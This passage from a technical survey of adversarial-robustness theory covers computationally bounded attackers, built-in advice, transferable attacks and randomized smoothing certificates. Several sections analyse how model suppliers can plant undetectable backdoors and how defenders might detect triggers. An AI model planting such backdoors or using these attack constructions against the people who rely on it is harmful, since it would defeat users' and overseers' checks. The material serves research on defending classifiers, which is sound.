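Garg and colleagues also prove a converse (Theorem 18, or Theorem 10 in the published version). Suppose some efficient learner produces classifiers with computational risk at most α and existential risk at least β, where β exceeds α by at least 1/poly(n). If examples are easy to sample and distances are easy to check, then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average.

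The proof turns the game into the problem of solving a Boolean formula. The challenger trains h, draws (x, y), and writes the conditions "x' is within the budget of x" and "h(x') ≠ y" as one formula whose unknowns include the bits of x'. Any solution gives a successful attack. A solution exists with probability at least β, but an efficient solver finds one with probability at most about α, since otherwise it would be a better attacker than the assumption allows. Combining many such formulas widens the gap between these probabilities, until almost every combined formula has a solution but efficient solvers almost never find one.

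Claiming that limiting the attacker's computation protects a classifier therefore implies that NP contains problems that are hard on average, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Garg and colleagues leave open whether such protection also implies that one-way functions exist. With a one-way function, whoever creates a puzzle by computing f(z) already knows the solution z, whereas the challenger here creates a puzzle without knowing how to solve it.

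### Facts built into a program

Computational risk, as defined above, can be misleading when applied to a single classifier. Suppose every input is an image with 128 spare bits, called its tag, which the attacker may rewrite freely. The classifier contains a stored value v and a hash function, which turns any string into one of fixed length and is hard to reverse. It labels an image correctly unless the image's tag hashes to v. Exactly one tag, t*, hashes to v. The person who set up the classifier drew t* at random, stored its hash as v and deleted t*. No ordinary image has the tag t*, so the ordinary risk is 0. The existential risk is 1, because the attacker could write t* into any image.

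Nobody knows t*, so an attacker has to guess it. Making 2⁶⁰ guesses would take about 37 years at a billion per second, and the chance of success would be 2⁶⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 3 in 10²¹, so this classifier is safe for practical purposes.

The program "write t* into the spare bits", with the 128 bits of t* included in its text, is small and fast, and it fools the classifier on every image. There are 2¹²⁸ programs of this form, one for each tag, and nobody can tell which one is right. But R_s(h) is a maximum over all circuits of size s, including the right one, so R_s(h) equals 1 even for small s. "No efficient attacker exists" is therefore false for this classifier, even though nobody can attack it.

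Requiring the attacker to be a uniform program matters only for an infinite family of classifiers, with an n-bit tag for every n. If there is only one classifier, with a 128-bit tag, the program's text can include the tag. No finite text can list the tags for every n, so a uniform program has to compute them. A non-uniform program can have the right tag built into its circuit for each n. Complexity theorists call such built-in information advice.

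Advice can even include facts that no program can compute for every n, such as whether the nth computer program ever stops. The answer for each n is a single bit, which the nth circuit can contain.

### Three ways to repair the claim

One repair is to fix the attacker's program before drawing the tag, so that a tag written into the program is only one guess. If the hash function reveals nothing useful, a program that makes q guesses succeeds with probability about q/2¹²⁸ over the draw of the tag. Every small program therefore fails on almost every tag, even though for each tag some small program succeeds, because the successful program can differ from tag to tag. The game of Garg and colleagues includes this kind of randomness when the challenger trains h on newly drawn examples.

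Another repair is to put the randomness into the inputs, as the signature construction does. Its classifier can be a fixed, public function with no secret to build into an attack. Each input comes with a new verification key, and a polynomial-size circuit cannot store forged signatures for more than a negligible fraction of the possible keys. The guarantee therefore holds for one fixed classifier, even against non-uniform attackers.

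A third approach changes the form of the theorem instead of the classifier. It comes from *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007), which addresses the same difficulty for hash functions. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same hash. Every hash function has collisions because there are more strings than hash values, so some short program prints one. People who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that nobody knows such a program, which is hard to express mathematically.

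The standard solution is to define security for a family of hash functions and choose one at random using a public key. Rogaway objects that this does not describe the functions people use. NIST, the US standards institute, published SHA-1 as a single function and never said it had been chosen at random. He sees no difficulty in theory for uniform attackers, since one program would have to print a collision for every output length. But that argument also concerns an infinite family rather than a single function like SHA-1.

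Rogaway therefore looks at how theorems use collision resistance. A typical theorem is that if an efficient attack on some protocol exists, then so does an efficient program for finding collisions. For a single hash function, such a program always exists, so the theorem holds whether or not the protocol is secure. He proposes that the theorem instead give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on the protocol into a collision, so that anyone who knows how to break the protocol also knows how to find a collision.

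The hidden-tag classifier has a very short procedure of this kind, which runs the attack on any image and reads the spare bits of the result. If the attack succeeded, those bits are t*, because the classifier makes no other errors. So anyone who can attack this classifier can reverse the hash of v. This statement is true of one fixed classifier and is not about which programs exist.

A guarantee in this form depends on what people know, which changes. In 2017, researchers published a SHA-1 collision using a program that had in a sense existed all along. Assumptions about signatures should also carry a date. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an AI-found attack that cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of the HAWK signature scheme from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme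 from the US standardization process a day later.

### When someone holds the advice

The hidden-tag example assumed that the person who set up the classifier deleted t*. If they had kept it, they could fool the classifier whenever they wanted, and an outsider would have no feasible way to find the weakness. A weakness planted in a model for later use is called a backdoor.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes earlier work in which Goldwasser and others showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Later work found ways to mitigate these backdoors, but only for certain regression tasks, in which the correct answer is a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the input.

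Advice therefore matters in practice when a model comes from an outside supplier, because a claim that covers only attackers without advice does not cover the supplier or anyone who buys or steals the supplier's secret. A certificate for an input x covers these attackers too, since it rules out every harmful member of B(x, ε), including any that the supplier knows about.

### Why a full table does not fit

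Circuits can have useful facts built in. For most attack maps, however, a small circuit cannot match the existential attacker by storing the whole map, because the table is too big. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so even a table with one bit per input, such as whether to flip the first bit, has 2ⁿ bits.

To describe a two-input gate, we need to say what it computes and where its inputs come from. In a circuit of a billion gates, this takes about 64 bits per gate, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits in all. A table that stores one output bit for each 128-bit input has 2¹²⁸ bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. There are far more possible tables than circuits of this size, so hardly any tables can be computed by such a circuit.

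This argument applies to most tables, but we can't use it for a particular table, because a short rule such as "write t*" may generate the whole table. To show that no small circuit attacks a particular task, we need an assumption like the unforgeability of signatures.

The argument also fails when there are few inputs. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images of 784 bytes each, so a list of the best attack on each image takes about 8 megabytes. If a claim covers only a fixed, published test set, a small program with this list built in does as well as the existential attacker. Limiting computation constrains the attacker only when the inputs are drawn after its program is fixed.

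### When efficient attackers do nearly as well

For some distributions, limiting the attacker to polynomial time makes little difference. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove this for product distributions, in which the coordinates of an input are independent of each other. They use the error-region condition and count how many coordinates the attacker changes. If a classifier has an ordinary error of μ, a polynomial-time attacker can raise it to any ρ below 1 by changing, on average, at most

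(2/μ) √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

of the n coordinates. The attacker needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the ability to run it, look up correct labels and draw random inputs.

The attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, the attacker fills in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counts the errors to estimate the probability that the finished input will be misclassified. The attacker changes the coordinate only if another value would raise this probability by about 1/√n, or if the current value would lower it sharply. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, only about √n increases of this size are possible.

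For uniformly random strings, this attack finds the kind of harmful inputs that Diochnos and colleagues had proved to exist, but it may change many more bits. To raise the error from 1% to 50%, the formula allows about 235√n changes, compared with 1.52√n in the earlier bound. For strings of a million bits, that is about 235,000 changes against 1,520. For strings shorter than about 55,000 bits, the formula gives no useful bound because it allows more changes than there are bits. It also gives no bound if μ is below 2/√n, whereas attackers with unlimited computing power can exploit far smaller errors.

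The result does not contradict the signature construction, because the signature depends on x and the key, so the coordinates of the inputs are not independent. Photographs do not have independent coordinates either, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the theorem does not settle what efficient attackers can do to image classifiers.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking neural networks is hard in general. Given a ReLU network, an input x and a budget ε, deciding whether some x' within ε gets a different label is NP-complete. The proof uses the fact that ReLU units can compute logic. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1. A network can therefore evaluate any Boolean formula, so finding an input that changes the label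 can be as hard as finding values that make the formula true.

Defending a network by training it is harder still. Deciding whether some allowed setting of the parameters makes the network robust is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even for a single input. Like detecting backdoor triggers, this is a "there exists, for all" problem, because there must exist a setting of the parameters that makes every x' harmless. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry between attack and defence helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences.

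The order reverses if the defender waits for the input. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack defence runs an exact attack on each input and certifies the prediction only if no change within ε would alter it. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for each input. An attacker with a budget larger than ε must find an x' that gets the wrong label and has no differently labelled input within ε, which is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Gluch and colleagues prove a related result for a specially built task with many valid answers per input. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes more after seeing the input can resist attackers who defeat every model that has the same training budget and is published in advance.

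This hardness does not make an ordinary network safe, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose networks that encode difficult formulas and did not examine whether training would produce such networks. A security claim requires the attack to be hard on almost every input the attacker will meet, as forging signatures is meant to be.

Their own measurements suggest that attacking ordinary networks is easy. On small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they computed the exact distance from each input to the nearest one with a different label. They then ran seven standard attacks, none of which is guaranteed to find that nearest input, and kept the closest result. On average, it was only 2.04% to 4.65% further away than the true nearest input. For these networks, a defender who assumed the attacker could use only those seven methods could claim a budget only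 about 2% to 5% larger than against the existential attacker. The comparison covers only small networks because computing exact distances for large ones takes a great deal of computation.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove that limiting the attacker helps in some tasks, but leave open whether image classification or any other natural task is among them. They see reason for optimism because the number of possible perturbations grows exponentially with input length, and because some defences have resisted all known attacks even though nobody can certify them. They suggest developing certificates that cover only efficient attackers, which might prove more about such defences. Their 2022 paper still lists the question about real-world problems as open.

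Gluch and colleagues have since proved a result that covers every learnable classification task, but it allows attackers to submit any input that the defender cannot tell from a natural one. For a given size S, if circuits somewhat smaller than √S can learn the task, then there is a single attacker of size about S that defeats every defender much smaller than √S, or a single defender of size about S that resists every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. The theorem does not determine which exists for image classification. Even if the defender exists, the guarantee is modest, since a defender with a trillion gates is, ignoring constants, guaranteed to resist only attackers with far fewer than a million.

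## Deciding whether the attack may depend on the classifier

"Every classifier in this class has an attacker that defeats it" allows a different attacker for each classifier. "One attacker defeats every classifier in this class" is a stronger claim, because the same attack must work whichever classifier the defender uses. The classifiers h and g on the number line showed this difference for an attacker who sees only the input.

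The existential risk is defined for a given classifier, so it assumes an attacker who can tailor inputs to that classifier. This assumption fits a published model, or one that anybody can query. An attacker who can't access the model has to prepare inputs in advance, perhaps by testing them on other models, and succeeds only if the same inputs also fool the defender's model.

### Two classifiers and two perturbations

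Suppose there is only one input, which the attacker can change to a or b. Classifier 1 errs only on a, and classifier 2 errs only on b. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| Attack | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |

Both classifiers have an existential risk of 1, but neither perturbation defeats both. The attacker always wins if the defender has to choose first, but always loses if the order is reversed, because the defender can then pick the classifier that gets the chosen perturbation right.

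Coin tosses remove this dependence on order. If the defender chooses between the classifiers by tossing a fair coin, an attacker who has already committed to a or b succeeds half the time. An attacker who tosses a fair coin between a and b also succeeds half the time, whichever classifier is in use. Each side can therefore announce its odds in advance without doing worse, provided the other side does not see how the coin lands. Random perturbations did not help the attacker against a known classifier, but here they raise the success rate that the attacker can guarantee from 0 to 1/2.

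If each of k classifiers errs only on its own distinct perturbation and the defender picks a classifier uniformly at random, an attacker who must choose a perturbation before the draw succeeds with probability at most 1/k. With k = 100, every classifier has an existential risk of 1, but no universal attack succeeds more than 1% of the time. Breaking each model in a class separately is therefore weak evidence that one attack breaks them all.

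The defender needs the coin only because the class is so small. If we add a classifier 3 that errs only on some third perturbation, a majority vote of the three is never wrong.

### An attack prepared without seeing the classifier

Degwekar and colleagues look for tasks that are easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. Their demanding definition of "hard" requires a single efficient attacker who receives an input and can draw labelled examples but never sees the classifier. When the two labels are equally likely, no efficient classifier may label the attacked inputs correctly with probability noticeably above 1/2. In one version of the definition, no efficient robust classifier exists, while in the other, one exists but no efficient learner can find it.

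Their construction for the first version uses a function g that turns a string of n bits into a single bit, and that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. This takes no cryptographic assumption, because a function chosen at random has a good chance of being this hard. To generate an example:

1. Choose a label y and a random string x.
2. Let c be g(x) if y is 0, and the opposite bit if y is 1.
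3. Encode the pair (x, c) with an error-correcting code.
4. Output y, followed by the encoded pair.

An ordinary classifier reads the first bit and is always right. The attacker erases this bit by setting it to 0 on every input. An efficient classifier can still decode x and c, but to get the label it has to compare c with g(x), which it cannot compute, so this single change defeats every efficient classifier. A classifier with unlimited time can compute g(x), and it stays correct even if the attacker changes an eighth of the encoded bits, which is 1,000 changes in an 8,000-bit encoding.

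For the second version, Degwekar and colleagues replace g with a pseudorandom function, which can be computed quickly with a secret key but looks random to anyone without it. Such functions exist if one-way functions do. A classifier with the key built in is efficient and robust, but a learner sees only examples, which don't help it predict the function's value on a new x.

The label bit may look like a trick, and Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty here comes from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbation. In another of their tasks, the perturbation creates the difficulty. Label 0 strings satisfy a set of parity conditions, each requiring certain positions to contain an even number of ones. Label 1 strings are label 0 strings with every bit flipped. A learner can use linear algebra to work out the conditions from examples, and can also generate new examples. The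 attacker flips a few bits at random.

When their parameter n is 10,000, strings have 80,000 bits and the attacker flips 31 of them. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of decoding noisy strings, called learning parity with noise, no efficiently learned classifier does better than chance on the altered strings. But whoever sets up the task can still classify them by keeping a secret list of 10,000 conditions, each involving only 31 positions. An unaltered label 0 string meets all the conditions, and an unaltered label 1 string meets none, because 31 is odd. Each flipped bit affects at most 31 conditions, so even 100 flips affect at most 3,100, and most of the conditions still indicate the right label. The attacker uses the same random noise on every input and doesn't need to know the label or the classifier.

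### What universality adds and what it costs

These theorems conclude that an attacker exists, so requiring that attacker to be universal makes the results stronger. No efficient defender can escape the attack by switching to another model or keeping the model secret.

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If a robust classifier exists, but a single efficient universal attacker limits every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy, then one-way functions exist. The proof compares the attacked inputs with label 0 to those with label 1. The robust classifier separates the two groups, so their distributions are far apart, but no efficient program can distinguish them. A known theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function, as long as both are easy to sample.

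This argument needs one fixed pair of distributions. A classifier-specific attacker produces a different pair for each classifier, and none of these pairs has to be hard for every program to separate. The converse therefore does not cover classifier-specific attackers, which makes it weaker.

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images led to new cryptography, so they suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably also an efficient way to learn one that researchers haven't found yet. But the best-known attacks on image classifiers adapt each perturbation to the model. If only attacks of this kind succeed on a natural task, the task doesn't satisfy the theorem's hypothesis, so this optimism doesn't extend to it.

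They leave open whether hardness against classifier-specific attackers also implies that one-way functions exist, but they give a partial result. Suppose that for every efficient classifier, there is an attacker who can query it and finds errors on at least 40% of inputs. Then for every time limit T, a single attacker defeats all classifiers that run within T, but this attacker may need more time than T by a polynomial factor. A one-way function must be quick to compute and still resist programs that run for much longer, so an attacker slower than the classifiers it defeats is not enough to build one.

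### When the order of moves stops mattering

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second brings no advantage when an equilibrium exists. The equilibrium is pure if neither side randomizes and mixed if they may randomize. The game with a and b has only a mixed equilibrium.

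Pydi and Jog prove that a pure equilibrium exists for two labels and the 0-1 loss when the defender may choose any decision region. Their attacker chooses a new distribution of inputs for each label, within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. The result covers real vectors and some more general spaces in which every two points have a midpoint.

In the number-line example, the inputs are 0.5 with label 1 and −0.5 with label 0, and the budget is 0.6. If the attacker moves both inputs to 0, the classifier receives the same number for either label, so every classifier is wrong half the time. The defender can limit the error to one half with a classifier that always outputs 1, since it errs only on label 0. Neither side can do better, so it makes no difference who moves first.

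Moving both inputs to 0 is thus a universal attack with a success rate of at least 1/2 against every classifier. A classifier-specific attacker always succeeds against h, which switches labels at 0. The equilibrium implies that a universal attacker does as well as a classifier-specific one against the best classifier, but the classifier-specific attacker may do much better against a classifier trained in practice.

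"Pure" also needs care, because a distribution can split identical inputs between several destinations. Suppose half of all inputs are 0 with label 1, a quarter are −1 with label 0, a quarter are 1 with label 0, and the budget is 0.5. The attacker can move −1 to −0.5 and 1 to 0.5, and send half of the inputs at 0 to each of these points. Both labels are then equally likely at each point, so every classifier errs half the time. An attack map has to send all the inputs at 0 to the same place. If it sends them to 0.5, a classifier that outputs 1 at 0.5 and 0 at −0.5 errs on only a quarter of inputs. Against a known classifier, a map does as well as any distribution, but an attacker who must commit before the classifier is chosen can do worse if limited to maps.

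Results about equilibria therefore depend on which strategies each side may use. In a differently defined game, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) finds no pure equilibrium, and proves that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one in the worst case. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, argue that both sides need to randomize. They prove that the game then has no duality gap, meaning that each side can guarantee as much by committing first as it could get by moving second. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore always exist, and the paper gives algorithms for finding a mixture of classifiers close to equilibrium.

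Finding such mixtures is harder than proving that they exist. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that some general methods for computing mixed equilibria assume unconstrained strategies, whereas an attacker's perturbations must stay within the budget.

### One input distribution for a whole class of models

Gluch and colleagues use a game of this kind to study what they call a transferable attack, a single procedure that generates inputs without seeing any model and fools every defender below a certain size. A universal perturbation fools one model on most inputs, whereas a transferable attack fools all models in a class with one distribution of inputs. The defender answers each input and may also flag it as suspicious. To succeed, the attack must cause many errors, and small defenders must flag its inputs about as often as they flag natural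 ones. Both conditions are needed because the attacker could often cause errors by sending inputs unlike anything in the data, and ordinary inputs would satisfy the flagging condition.

If no transferable attack exists, each attacker fails against some defender, but that defender may differ from one attacker to the next. A defence requires a single defender who withstands every attacker, so the absence of a transferable attack does not by itself guarantee a defence. For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable task has a transferable attack or a defence if the winning side is allowed to be about the square of its opponents' size.

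The square comes from the proof, which uses a table with a row for every attacker of about √S gates and a column for every defender of about that size. Each entry is the defender's chance of a correct answer plus the defender's ability to tell attacked inputs from natural ones. By the minimax theorem, the table has a value when both sides randomize. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only about √S circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. A circuit that contains all the circuits in one such strategy has about √S × √S = S gates.

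If the value is low, the attackers' mixture is the transferable attack. If it is high, the defender publishes an ordinary learned model and keeps the defenders' mixture for checking inputs. The defender flips a private coin to choose between two checks. One flags an input if the mixture classifies it as suspicious, and the other flags it if the mixture and the model give different labels.

The theorem's guarantees are modest. For a task that small circuits can learn with 1% error, it guarantees one of two outcomes. In the first, a single attack makes every small defender err on at least 10% of the attack's inputs, and the defender flags those inputs at a rate less than 1 percentage point away from its rate on natural inputs. In the second, there is a defence that, against every small attacker, either keeps the error rate below 25% or flags the attacker's inputs at a rate at least 0.005 percentage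 points away from the natural one. Detecting so small a difference could take on the order of a hundred million inputs, so the theorem is more useful for showing which side has an advantage in principle than for providing a practical defence.

For particular tasks the results can be much stronger. In one, each natural input contains a public encryption key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model can therefore output y. The attacker replaces y with a random bit and leaves the encryption unchanged. Every efficient model then errs about half the time, and none can detect the attack, because doing so would require breaking the encryption. As in the label-bit construction, the attack corrupts a readable copy of the label, and models can't recover the other copy. Gluch and colleagues also show how to extend any classification task in this way without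 changing the labels of natural inputs, so good performance on natural data can't rule out such an attack.

Another task has a defence that works against attackers of any size. The inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label switches from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. The defender learns a threshold from examples and flags any number between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The model can be wrong only inside this gap, so the defender flags every error. With enough examples, natural inputs rarely fall in this gap, so the defender rarely flags them.

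The general theorem relies on each input having only one correct label, so if the model and the mixture disagree, at least one of them is wrong. When a task has many valid answers, such as writing text, disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many valid answers that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the advantage in size is slightly less than quadratic. They leave open whether a quadratic advantage would be enough for all such tasks, and whether classification needs one.

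### When the attacker chooses the distance measure last

So far the attacker has chosen a perturbation from a fixed set. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020) let the attacker choose the set itself after the defender has trained the model. They consider this realistic because no single distance captures every change that people fail to notice, such as altering a few pixels, shifting the whole image or rotating it slightly.

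A small version of their construction has three secret keys. Each input consists of three encryptions of its label, one under each key. The distance measure allows the attacker to rewrite only one of the three encryptions. The keys are very long, and the model can store only one.

A defender who knows the measure before training can have the model store the key for a protected position and read the label there, so the attacker can't change the prediction. If the attacker chooses the measure after training, they can first query the model with altered inputs to find out which position it reads. They then pick the measure that lets them alter that position and put an encryption of the opposite label there. The model can't read the other two positions, so it gets every such input wrong. A model with room for all three keys could take a majority vote over the three labels, which would make it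 safe under any of the measures.

In the full construction there are n keys of ℓ bits each. One key is enough if the defender knows the measure in advance, but an attacker who chooses it later can defeat any efficient classifier whose model is smaller than (n/2)ℓ bits. With n = 10,000 and ℓ = 10¹⁰, that is 10¹⁰ bits compared with 5 × 10¹³. (The paper's own illustration, with the same n and ℓ, gives a lower figure of 2.5 × 10¹² bits.)

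The limit on size is essential because a defender with unlimited storage could keep all the training data, wait for the attacker to reveal the measure, and only then train. The order matters because training compresses the data and discards what the defender did not expect to need.

The task is artificial, and Döttling and colleagues do not show that image classifiers face the same limit. But they cite experiments in which changing the measure was enough to break a defence. A guarantee for a perturbation set fixed before training therefore gives no assurance about a set the attacker picks after studying the model.

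### When the trigger comes before the backdoored model

A random draw at the right moment can also help the defender. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an attacker who alters the model and leaves the input alone. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f from some class.
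2. Chance draws an input from this distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The trigger is drawn at random because hiding a backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose it. The timing of the draw also matters. Suppose inputs are equally likely 20-bit strings, and every classifier in the class outputs 1 on exactly one string, its marked string. If the attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The backdoored classifier then has to output 1 there, so the trigger must be its marked string. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever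 the classifier outputs 1 on the input received. An ordinary input sets off a false alarm about once in a million times.

If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f, it can pick an f that marks the trigger and a backdoored classifier that marks some other random string. The two classifiers still disagree on the trigger. But the defender receives a classifier with a random marked string and an unrelated random input, exactly as in an untampered case, so it can do no better than guess.

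With the moves in the proper order, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension d of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in the class can give every possible pattern of labels. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability close to 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and that no defender can otherwise. The defender repeatedly trains a new classifier on a few inputs labelled by the suspect classifier, then takes the majority vote of the new classifiers on the input in question. Each sample must be small enough that it usually misses the inputs on which the backdoored classifier differs from f.

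Decision trees allow a much faster defence when all strings of bits are equally likely. A decision tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after p checks in f and q checks in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every string that matches the trigger on all the checked bits. These are at least 2^(−p−q) of all strings, so p + q must be at least 40, and either p or q must be at least 20. Because the attacker chose f before the draw, the trigger has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, about 0.1%, of reaching a leaf that deep in f. Otherwise, it reaches one that deep in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever an input needs 20 or more checks, and will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time, whether or not the tree is backdoored.

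Limited computing power can prevent a defender from detecting backdoors in general programs. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a method of scrambling programs) exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, even if the backdoored circuit differs from f only on the trigger. Their positive results also assume that the attacker's method works for a random trigger, so they do not cover an attacker who needs only one backdoor and can choose its trigger.

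## Deciding what the attacker sees of random choices and earlier answers

Many systems make random choices, either in training or when they answer. Write r for everything the defender draws at random. A per-input guarantee requires that

for every x, P_r[the system fails on x] ≤ δ,

while a simultaneous guarantee requires that

P_r[there is an x on which the system fails] ≤ δ.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) calls the per-input and simultaneous guarantees the "for each" and "for all" models. The simultaneous guarantee implies the per-input one, but the converse is false. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and the defender draws r uniformly at random from 1 to 1,000 and errs only on input r. Each input then fails with probability 0.001, but some input always fails.

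An oblivious attacker, who must choose an input before r is drawn, wins 0.1% of the time. An attacker who sees r always wins, because they can choose x as a function of r. The per-input guarantee holds in both cases, but it gives no useful bound on the second attacker's success. An attacker who cannot see r but can query the system will find the bad input after about 500 tries on average if the defender keeps the same r. If the defender draws a new r for every query, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is at most 0.001k.

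With finitely many inputs, a union bound turns a per-input guarantee into a simultaneous one, because the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If each of 1,000 inputs fails with probability at most one in a million, then the probability that any of them fails is at most one in a thousand. This doesn't help with images, because there are far too many possible images.

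### What a smoothing certificate covers

Randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies by a vote over noisy copies of the input. It provides both kinds of guarantee, each for a different classifier.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g gives x the label that f is most likely to give to x plus Gaussian noise, where the noise in each coordinate is independent and has standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the noisy copies of x their most common label with probability p > 1/2. Then g gives that same label to every x' whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

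R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof considers the f that would make g easiest to fool. Moving x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all classifiers that assign probability p to the top label at x, this probability drops the most for the one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. It drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R.

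The certificate therefore covers the whole ball at once. Despite the method's name, g is deterministic, so even an attacker who knows f and σ cannot change its answer within R.

But nobody can compute g exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues replace it with two estimates. To certify an image, they classify 100,000 noisy copies and calculate a lower bound that exceeds p with probability at most 0.001. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. To classify an image, they use far fewer copies, and with 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds. The classification procedure abstains unless one label has a clear lead, which keeps the probability of returning a label other than g(x) to at most 0.001.

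The two error probabilities of 0.001 cover different events. In certification, only the estimate of p at x can go wrong by chance. If that estimate is sound, the theorem covers every x' in the ball with no further risk. In prediction, the guarantee applies to each input separately, over noise drawn after x' arrives.

### What the deployed vote can still get wrong

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, object that the certificate describes a theoretical classifier "which does not exist in practice". In the example with R = 1.16, an attacker who moves x by 1.04 to x' may reduce the top label's probability to 60%. The ideal vote still returns the right label, but with two labels, a simple majority of 100 noisy copies is wrong about 1.7% of the time. An attacker who can submit x' 100 times therefore has an 82% chance of at least one error.

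Cohen and colleagues' abstention rule makes such errors very rare, but at 60% it abstains about nine times in ten. They acknowledge that an attacker can force abstentions in this way inside the certified radius. Their classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Like the claim for a globally robust network, a claim based on smoothing therefore has to specify whether an abstention counts as a success for the attacker.

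Because the deployed vote is random, Maho and colleagues also redefine an adversarial example as an input on which the finite vote differs from g's answer on the original with at least some chosen probability, such as 80%. An attacker would choose a low probability if one lucky answer is enough and a high one if the first attempt has to succeed.

Reusing the same noise for every prediction makes the vote repeatable, but it changes which guarantee applies. Suppose f errs on tiny scattered regions that cover 40% of the space, so that the correct label has probability 60% under the noise everywhere and the ideal vote is never wrong. For any particular x', a vote over 100 freshly drawn noisy copies has a wrong majority with probability 1.7%. If the attacker knows the 100 noise vectors in advance, they can test many nearby positions on their own computer. About one in 60 gives a wrong majority,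 and the deployed vote will be wrong at that position every time because it reuses the same noise.

An attacker can exploit this weakness only if they know the noise and f has enough structure. Otherwise, experiments suggest that keeping the noise secret contributes little. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compares smoothing that uses fresh noise with smoothing that resets the random seed before each prediction. Under a gradient-based attack, the two had about the same accuracy once they used five or more copies. The paper concludes that the resistance comes from averaging over nearby points.

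Maho and colleagues found that randomness helped against three attacks that use only the winning label. These attacks locate the boundary between labels by binary search, and answers that vary between queries disrupt the search. Voting over fewer copies therefore made the attacks less effective, although certifying a large radius requires more copies. An attacker who repeats each query can average out much of this variation, so the benefit depends on how many queries the system allows. The smallest changes that succeeded in these attacks were at least 30 times the certified radius. This gap may arise partly because the certificate is conservative and partly because the attacks are weak.

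### Ten thousand certificates

A failure probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately. If someone certifies all 10,000 images in a test set, an average of up to 10 certificates may be false. This holds whether or not the failures are independent. Reusing the same noise for every image could make failures cluster, so that most runs contain none and a few contain many.

The claim "all 10,000 certificates are correct, with probability at least 99.9%" is a simultaneous guarantee. By a union bound, it holds if each certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.001/10,000 = 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, lowering the failure probability from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷ reduces the largest radius that the procedure can certify only from about 3.81σ to about 3.60σ. Using 2.3 times as many copies restores the original radius.

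The guarantee needed depends on how people use the certificates. Ten false certificates hardly affect a reported accuracy, but an attacker can rerun the certification with more copies, look for images whose published radius was too large, and concentrate on those.

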